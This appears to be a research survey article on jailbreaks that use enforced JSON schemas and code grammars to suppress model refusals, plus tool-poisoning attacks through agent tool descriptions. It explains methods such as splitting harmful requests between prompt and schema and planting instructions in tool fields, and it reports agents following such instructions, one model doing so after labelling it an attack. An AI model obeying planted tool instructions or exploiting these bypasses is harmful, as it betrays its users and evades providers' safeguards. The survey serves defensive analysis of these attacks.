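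When a classifier refuses a request, developers can have Anthropic's service retry it on another Claude model. The fallback model that Anthropic recommends depends on the policy area, and some areas have none. If the answer is being streamed, the second model continues from the text the first had already written, much as it would after prefilling. Otherwise, it starts from the beginning. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards to each model's abilities, so a less capable model may be allowed to answer requests that are blocked on a stronger one.

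### Google and the open-source servers

When a filter intervenes, Google's Gemini interface reports a finish reason such as `SAFETY`. As of 2025, it had no separate field for a refusal by the model itself. Google has not published the design of its decoder, so outsiders can't tell whether a Gemini model can leave the schema to decline.

With vLLM and the similar program SGLang, the operator decides whether a refusal stays available. Both accept requests in OpenAI's format, but they don't include OpenAI's filters or its exception for refusals. The operator chooses the model, the grammar engine and any filter.

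A plain mask blocks function calls as well as apologies. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that many agents mark a function call with a tag, which the model can't produce while a JSON schema is active. An agent that should look something up before answering then can't use its tools. The mask would also block a tag for refusals unless the operator exempted it. Anthropic avoids the problem by keeping function calls and reasoning outside the grammar for its JSON answers. An operator could build something similar with vLLM's option to apply a schema only between certain tags, but an operator who wants harmful output has no reason to do so.

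### The model still has to choose it

Zhang and colleagues ran their schema attacks on the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with which OpenAI launched schemas for direct answers, so both models had the refusal field. With the harmful wording in the schema and no added guard, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded for every AdvBench request. A refusal would have counted as a failed attack, so the model never used the field for these requests, although it (or its filter) had turned down nearly all of them in plain words.

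One possible reason is that the decoder may allow a switch to the refusal field only at the first token. Any refusal would then have to start before the schema's fixed text appears in the answer, when the model may have processed little more than a harmless prompt. OpenAI hasn't said when the switch is possible. The other explanations, such as a lack of safety training on schemas, would apply even if the model could switch at any time.

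Anthropic promises more plainly that refusals take precedence, so it would be useful to know whether Claude does better. Zhang and colleagues could not test Claude at the time, and the ten models that Zhang, Lu and Li tested with code grammars did not include it. Anyone with an account has been able to run the test since Anthropic opened its beta over a year ago, but there still seem to be no published results.

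### A refusal token that no grammar can block

Zhang and colleagues propose reserving a refusal token that stays allowed at every step, whatever the grammar. They also suggest that the mask allow a marker for unsafe content, so that a service could act on it. Either would let a model refuse or flag unsafe content halfway through a record, which is impossible while the mask blocks even the end-of-text token.

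They only sketch the idea, and the details matter. Let $h$ be the model's probability for the refusal token at some step, and $Z_t$ the combined probability of the tokens that the grammar allows. The obvious method adds the refusal token to the mask and rescales as usual, which gives

$$q_t(\text{refuse}) = \frac{h}{h + Z_t}$$

However, $Z_t$ can be tiny for harmless reasons. Suppose a warehouse's schema requires a field named `zq_bin`. No model would choose that name unprompted, so its first token may have a probability of only 0.01%. If the refusal token also has a probability of 0.01%, the model will refuse half the time, even when the request is a harmless one for an item's shelf location.

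A better method lets the refusal token keep its own probability and divides the rest among the tokens that the grammar allows:

$$q_t(\text{refuse}) = h, \qquad q_t(v) = (1-h)\,\frac{p_t(v)}{Z_t}$$

The table compares the chance of a refusal at one step under the two methods, with invented numbers.

| Case | $h$ | $Z_t$ | Token added to the mask | Token keeps its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
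| Harmful request, model trained to use the token | 90% | 0.5% | 99.4% | 90% |
| Harmful request, model not trained to use it | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| Harmless request, odd field name | 0.01% | 0.01% | 50% | 0.01% |

Neither method helps in the second row. The model must have learned to use the token inside JSON, code and function arguments as well as in conversation.

Small errors also add up over a long answer. If a model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.01% at every step of a harmless 500-token record, the chance that the record breaks off is

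$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{500} \approx 5\%$$

That is far too many for a business that processes invoices. At 0.0001% per token, the figure drops to 0.05%, which most programs could handle with a retry. A service could also allow the token only at certain points, such as the start of each field, but the refusal would then come later.

Nobody appears to have tested an unblockable refusal token under an enforced grammar. The closest method is the side branch in *Any-Depth Alignment*, which prompts the model for a refusal outside the answer and has worked well on ordinary text. A provider can promise not to block the token, but anyone who runs an open model can still block it.

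### Marking what the schema forced

Zhang and colleagues suggest tracking where text came from. The decoder could do this by labeling each token to show whether the schema left the model any choice. The "free bits" in *Decode-Time Grammars* nearly do this, but they were designed for studying grammars and would need some changes to work as a safety label. Even when the schema fixes the text, several tokens can be allowed at a step, because the model may write `city` as one token or as `ci` and `ty`. Free bits would count that as a choice, although the resulting text is the same.

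Closed lists are a bigger problem. If the schema allows only "Paris" or "Rome", the model chooses one, but the caller wrote both words. A useful label would therefore distinguish text the schema fixed, text the model picked from the caller's list, and text the model composed.

Labels give an output filter better evidence but don't stop anything by themselves. They would have almost no effect on honest users, because the service can keep the labels to itself. They are less informative when a request is divided into harmless pieces that the model assembles. They have not yet been tested as a safety measure.

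### Limits on schemas and their authors

A cap on the length of fixed strings would target harmful requests written whole into a schema. OpenAI already has such caps, but they are far too high to block these requests. Field names, listed values and other fixed strings may total 120,000 characters, or about 20,000 English words. Anthropic's published limits cover the number of strict functions, optional fields and fields with alternative types, but not the length of text.

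A length cap low enough to exclude a sentence would hurt ordinary users. With a 40-character cap, a survey could not offer the answer "Neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with the service". The cap would still allow a harmful request split into short pieces.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a softer rule that flags schemas with a suspicious proportion of fixed text, or with content that doesn't match the prompt. They concede that it would raise false alarms, for example on a list of the world's countries, which is almost all fixed text. They tested neither version of the rule, but they did test guard models that read the schema, and these caught most of the one-piece requests. A rule about length would therefore mainly be a way to decide, with little computation, which schemas a guard model should read.

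Reading the schema need not take much compute. Anthropic already stores compiled schemas for reuse, and a service could store a safety verdict with each one. But Anthropic reuses the stored grammar when only a name or description has changed, since these don't affect the mask. Descriptions can still influence the model, so a verdict stored with the grammar could be out of date.

A provider or developer could also restrict who may write a schema. For example, an application might accept only schemas that its developer has approved in advance. This would stop end users and outside tool suppliers from introducing unapproved schemas, but it would not stop a malicious developer. It would also rule out products in which customers define their own fields, and agents that load new tools as they go would have to wait for approval. An application that always uses the same three schemas would lose no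 functionality, so it has no good reason to omit the restriction. No experiment has measured how many attacks the restriction would prevent, which depends on who the attackers are.

### The end of prefilled answers at Anthropic

Anthropic used to encourage prefilling. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for enforcing formats such as JSON, skipping introductions and keeping a role-play character consistent, and presented it as unique to Claude.

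Claude 4.6 and later models reject requests that end with an assistant message. This holds on Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as on Anthropic's own service, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the agent software maker Agno. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, Databricks customer cormierjohn quotes the error message for Claude Opus 4.7, according to which the conversation must end with a user message. The message doesn't include a reason, so it isn't clear whether safety played any part.

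The removal of prefilling in Claude 4.6 broke working programs. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, the developer ProAndMax complains that there was no transition period. ProAndMax's workaround turns the prefilled text into a system prompt instruction, which the model may not follow.

Rejecting prefilled answers stops callers from writing the start of the model's reply. Researchers have shown many times that prefilling weakens refusals, but no published test compares Claude before and after it stopped accepting prefilled answers. Open models still accept prefilled text because whoever runs them controls their entire input.

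According to ProAndMax, Anthropic's migration guide directs developers to structured outputs or a rewritten prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* likewise recommend strict schemas in place of forced calls. Structured outputs are an awkward replacement from a safety point of view, because a schema can also dictate text, and Anthropic's schemas accept constant values. Their advantage is that refusals officially override the schema, so their safety depends heavily on how well that exception works.

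### What the vendors were told

Zhang and colleagues informed OpenAI and Google in early 2025 and published after the agreed period of secrecy ended. They also notified the maintainers of XGrammar, the grammar engine used in their tests, who acknowledged the vulnerability. The researchers don't report what OpenAI or Google replied, and they note that they can't observe any countermeasures inside the companies' systems.

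GPT-5 came out months after the disclosure and still gave harmful answers to most of the divided requests, so any changes OpenAI made were not enough to protect it.

XGrammar's maintainers could not have solved the problem alone, because their software identifies which tokens fit a grammar. The model's developer sets, through training, which token means "I refuse," and whoever runs the server has to decide whether to allow that token.

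## How much does this add to what an attacker could already do?

A schema that gets past a refusal adds little for someone who already has an easier way to get the same answer. The added risk is the difference between what a person can do with the schema and the best they could do without it, so it varies from person to person.

### Someone who holds the model

A person who runs an open model can already write the start of its answers, alter its token probabilities or retrain it. Qi and colleagues undid most of Llama-2's refusals by retraining it on a hundred harmful examples. Using a grammar mainly saves an attacker some work, because the attack that Zhang, Lu and Li tested needs no retraining.

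Constraining output with a grammar isn't always the most effective attack. On RMCBench, a jailbreak written for coding models did better on Qwen2.5-7B (89.9% against 85.5%), and PAIR, an automated prompt-rewriting method, did better on Llama 3 8B (67.2% against 63.4%).

### A customer of a hosted service

A schema could add more for a paying customer, who can't change the model and has to get past the provider's filters. Zhang and colleagues used AdvBench to compare their divided attack with three automated, prompt-based jailbreaks on GPT-4o. Two of these, PAIR and TAP, use another model to keep refining the prompt.

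| Attack on GPT-4o | Success without a guard | Success with a guard | What the guard read |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 11.5% | 1.6% | The prompt |
| TAP | 24.4% | 0.4% | The prompt |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 96.0% | 26.0% | The prompt |
| Request divided between prompt and schema | 99.8% | 75.8% | The prompt and the schema |

Without a guard, the schema adds less than four percentage points to what AutoDAN-Turbo already achieves. With a guard, it adds about 50, but the guards were not the same. The prompt-based attacks faced whichever prompt guard worked best, while the divided attack faced GPT-4o reading both parts. (One passage in the paper calls this "the same" guard, but a note under the results says otherwise.)

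Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn against this kind of comparison in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They liken it to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Both numbers may be correct, but the difference between them doesn't show which treatment is better.

The mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if GPT-4o and Llama Guard had both checked the divided requests, with as little overlap as possible in the attacks they caught, about 47% of the attacks would still have succeeded, compared with 26% for AutoDAN-Turbo. The schema's advantage would shrink from 50 points to about 21, and a guard designed for divided requests might reduce it further.

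For malicious code, the grammar's advantage over existing jailbreaks varies widely between models. On RMCBench, the Python grammar beat the jailbreak for coding models by 45 points on MiniMax-M2.7 but by only 2 on GPT-5, and it did 2 points worse on GPT-OSS-120B. On MalwareBench, hand-written jailbreak templates got GPT-5 to write code that did what the request asked 24.2% of the time, compared with 19.1% for the grammar.

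A well-equipped attacker can also use Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a strong alternative that needs no schema. It searches automatically for text that a provider's classifiers fail to recognise as part of an attack. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past Anthropic's current classifier 92% to 100% of the time on three Claude models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, call it the strongest known jailbreak against deployed classifiers.

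A schema attack takes far fewer attempts than searching for a working jailbreak prompt. Zhang and colleagues report that their attacks need about one query to the target model, compared with about 20 for PAIR and TAP and thousands for some methods that optimise a prompt mathematically. A provider that watches for accounts with many failed attempts would therefore have fewer failures to detect. The schema probably adds most for an attacker with little skill or patience, provided someone else has already published a working method.

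### A user of somebody else's application

A visitor to a website gains something only if the site lets visitors influence the schema. Even then, most visitors could open a developer account and send a schema directly, so they benefit mainly because the site pays for the requests and the account is in its name. The site can reduce the second benefit by labelling requests by end customer, as Anthropic now allows.

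The site's owner has more to lose, since a provider may suspend the site's account over what a visitor did with it.

### A supplier of tools

A hostile tool supplier usually wants to make other people's agents act against their users, which doesn't require the model to produce forbidden text. Suppose an agent loads a recipe tool whose description includes an instruction to add the supplier's brand of butter to every shopping list. The agent reads the instruction along with the rest of the description and may follow it, even though the user never asked for butter.

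This works because the model reads the schema as text, whether or not a decoder enforces it. The taxonomy *MCP-38* (2026) notes that any field of a tool's schema can carry such instructions, including titles and default values, so a check that reads only the main description is incomplete. The agent may not have to call the hostile tool. According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), one tool's description can change the arguments the model gives to another supplier's tool, such as the recipient of an email. Of the applications in that study, only Claude Desktop checked the arguments before running the call.

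The largest recent test is by Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. In July 2026 they gave agents a harmless task, a set of legitimate tools, a malicious tool and a folder containing a planted secret. They tested combinations of 18 models, 12 agent frameworks (software that connects a model to its tools) and 45 attack scenarios, and actually executed the tools. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs.

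The secret verifiably reached the attacker's server in 255 of the 2,113 runs counted as successes. Those 255 are 2.8% of all valid runs. In another 487, the agent contacted the server without delivering the secret. In the rest, the agent made calls that served the attacker's purpose, but most of these calls could not have delivered the secret because the hostile tool was a dummy. The true rate of working theft is therefore between 2.8% and 22.9%.

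The model mattered far more than the framework:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Fable 5's figure leaves out 68 runs that a content filter stopped before the model produced any output. In 4 of Sonnet 5's 10 failures, the model correctly labeled the instruction an attack and then carried it out.

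None of the frameworks had a deliberate defence. Pydantic AI did better than most (16.6%), but only because it rejects two tools with the same name. A simple text scanner caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 7.2% of harmless descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four vendors, and all were rejected.

Models have improved at resisting these attacks. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark, tested 20 agents and recorded attack success rates of up to 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. In the July test, Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs, or 42%. The two tests used different scenarios, but the difference in refusal rates is large.

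*COPEX* reports much higher attack success rates for some of the same models, at 67.5% for GPT-5.5 and 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Much of the difference comes from the choice of attacks. *COPEX* includes flaws in the client software and in network connections that the model can't observe, and two of these attacks succeeded every time against all nine models. Attacks using tool descriptions that alter the user's parameters never succeeded against Opus 4.7 but succeeded two-thirds of the time against GPT-5.5.

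In *COPEX*, scanning the user's task, the tool schemas and the tools' responses cut the attack success rate from 80.6% to 41.2% across eight types of attack. Scanning made no clear difference to attacks that altered parameters, which succeeded 55% of the time without it and 60% with it, though each figure comes from only 20 runs.

A tool connection gives an outside supplier access to other people's agents that it wouldn't otherwise have. This adds risk whether or not the agents use constrained decoding.

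### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

Nearly all the jailbreak figures depend on a model to judge the answers. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked four automated judges against human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of its positive verdicts was wrong. Three small general-purpose models had fewer false positives (6% to 19% of their positive verdicts) but found only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer reversed 39% to 88% of their correct verdicts. Gao did not test GPT-4o, the judge that Zhang and colleagues used.

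In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a jailbreak that translates requests into Zulu was judged successful only 2.7% of the time, which they attribute to the judge not understanding Zulu. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which tested small models, concludes that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

Errors by the judge probably don't explain the 99.8% result. The judge would have to call almost everything in this format harmful, but it rejected about three-quarters of Llama 3 8B's answers to divided requests.

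Random variation can't explain it either. *The Great Pretender* (2026) found that judging each answer once gives success rates 12 to 24 points higher than a stricter test with ten judgements. But if a single judgement fails only 0.2% of the time on average, then the share of answers that would pass ten in a row is at least

$$1 - 10 \times 0.002 = 98\%$$

No such reassurance is possible for a middling figure like GPT-5's 55.5% under the Python grammar.

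The requests themselves are a bigger problem. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), several dozen AdvBench requests are all versions of building a bomb, so its 520 items amount to far fewer than 520 separate tests. It also includes requests a text model can't fulfill, such as producing a music video that promotes gun violence. The attack that put the whole request in the schema scored 100% on AdvBench with GPT-4o, so the judge must have accepted something less than a music video, perhaps a script for one.

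### Would the answers be any use?

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure usefulness on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a score from the StrongREJECT benchmark. It multiplies the success rate by the average of two ratings, for how convincing and how specific the answers are:

$$\text{score} = \text{success rate} \times \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{convincing} + \text{specific})$$

The divided attack scored 0.98, AutoDAN-Turbo 0.87, TAP 0.23 and PAIR 0.10. The researchers attribute the low scores to vague, evasive answers, but all the scores are close to the attacks' plain success rates on GPT-4o (99.8%, 96.0%, 24.4% and 11.5% respectively). If the success rates on Gemini were similar, TAP and PAIR scored low mainly because they seldom worked, and the ratings added little to the success rates.

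Neither rating measures whether an answer is correct. A confident recipe with the wrong oven temperature is both convincing and specific.

Other researchers have measured correctness by applying jailbreaks to questions with known answers. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that some jailbreaks cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%. Zhu and colleagues have since found that the loss shrinks as models improve. Across 28 jailbreaks and five science benchmarks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks disguised the request with a cipher, which weaker models often failed to decode.

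Small models failed at divided requests for much the same reason, which suggests that this kind of attack will work better on stronger models unless their safety training also improves. Accuracy still fell more on multi-step problems than on factual recall. None of the 28 jailbreaks used an enforced schema, and *The Format Tax* showed that enforcing one can lower accuracy by itself. Running the same science questions through a divided schema would show how good the answers are without requiring harmful material.

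### Do these results apply to the models of late 2026?

The newest commercial models in the two grammar studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. One model generation made little difference to the divided attack. Without a guard, it succeeded 99.4% of the time on GPT-4o and 94.3% on GPT-5, averaged over five test sets.

Developers report that newer models are harder to jailbreak. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on internal and external attempts to break it. Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, although the related Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. These findings cover jailbreaks in general, and a model that resists nearly every harmful prompt could still be unable to refuse when a grammar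 permits no refusal.

Published results for attacks that reach an agent from outside are more relevant. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of attacks hidden in material such as emails, web pages and tool responses. Anthropic says Mythos 5 had the best result so far on the security company Gray Swan's benchmark for such attacks.

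Recent Claude models have successfully resisted hostile tools, which suggests that developers can train models to overcome a weakness once they take it seriously. That resistance may not extend to schemas that fix the model's words, because a model can ignore an instruction in a tool description but can't output a token that the decoder has masked.

### A structural flaw or one more jailbreak?

There is a good case that the weakness is structural. Schema attacks worked on 13 models from several developers and with two grammar engines, and in a separate study, ordinary code grammars increased harmful output on all ten models. The cause is partly the arithmetic of masking, which a new model version doesn't change, so any service that applies the same mask to refusals and answers will have the problem.

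The token mask disables only one check, the model's own refusal. AutoDAN-Turbo had already overcome that on GPT-4o without a schema, and hosted services now also check the output. The 75.8% figure comes from a guard that checked only the request, so it doesn't show how the attack would fare against a classifier that checks the whole exchange, including the output in which the model puts the pieces together. For hosted services with such a classifier, "one more jailbreak" seems the better description for now, although Boundary Point Jailbreaking shows that determined attackers can beat good classifiers too. For open models without filters, the flaw is structural, but the people who could exploit it already have other methods.

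All these studies measure what happens once an attack has been delivered. As *COPEX* points out, real-world risk also depends on how common attacks are, what access they need and what they cost. Hiding text in a schema's listed values is evidently an easy idea to come by, since Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others had independently and publicly discussed it. It is much harder to establish how often anyone uses it to do harm. Misuse of a private model leaves no public trace, and misuse of a hosted one is visible mainly to the provider, which would have to keep and examine the schemas as well as the prompts.
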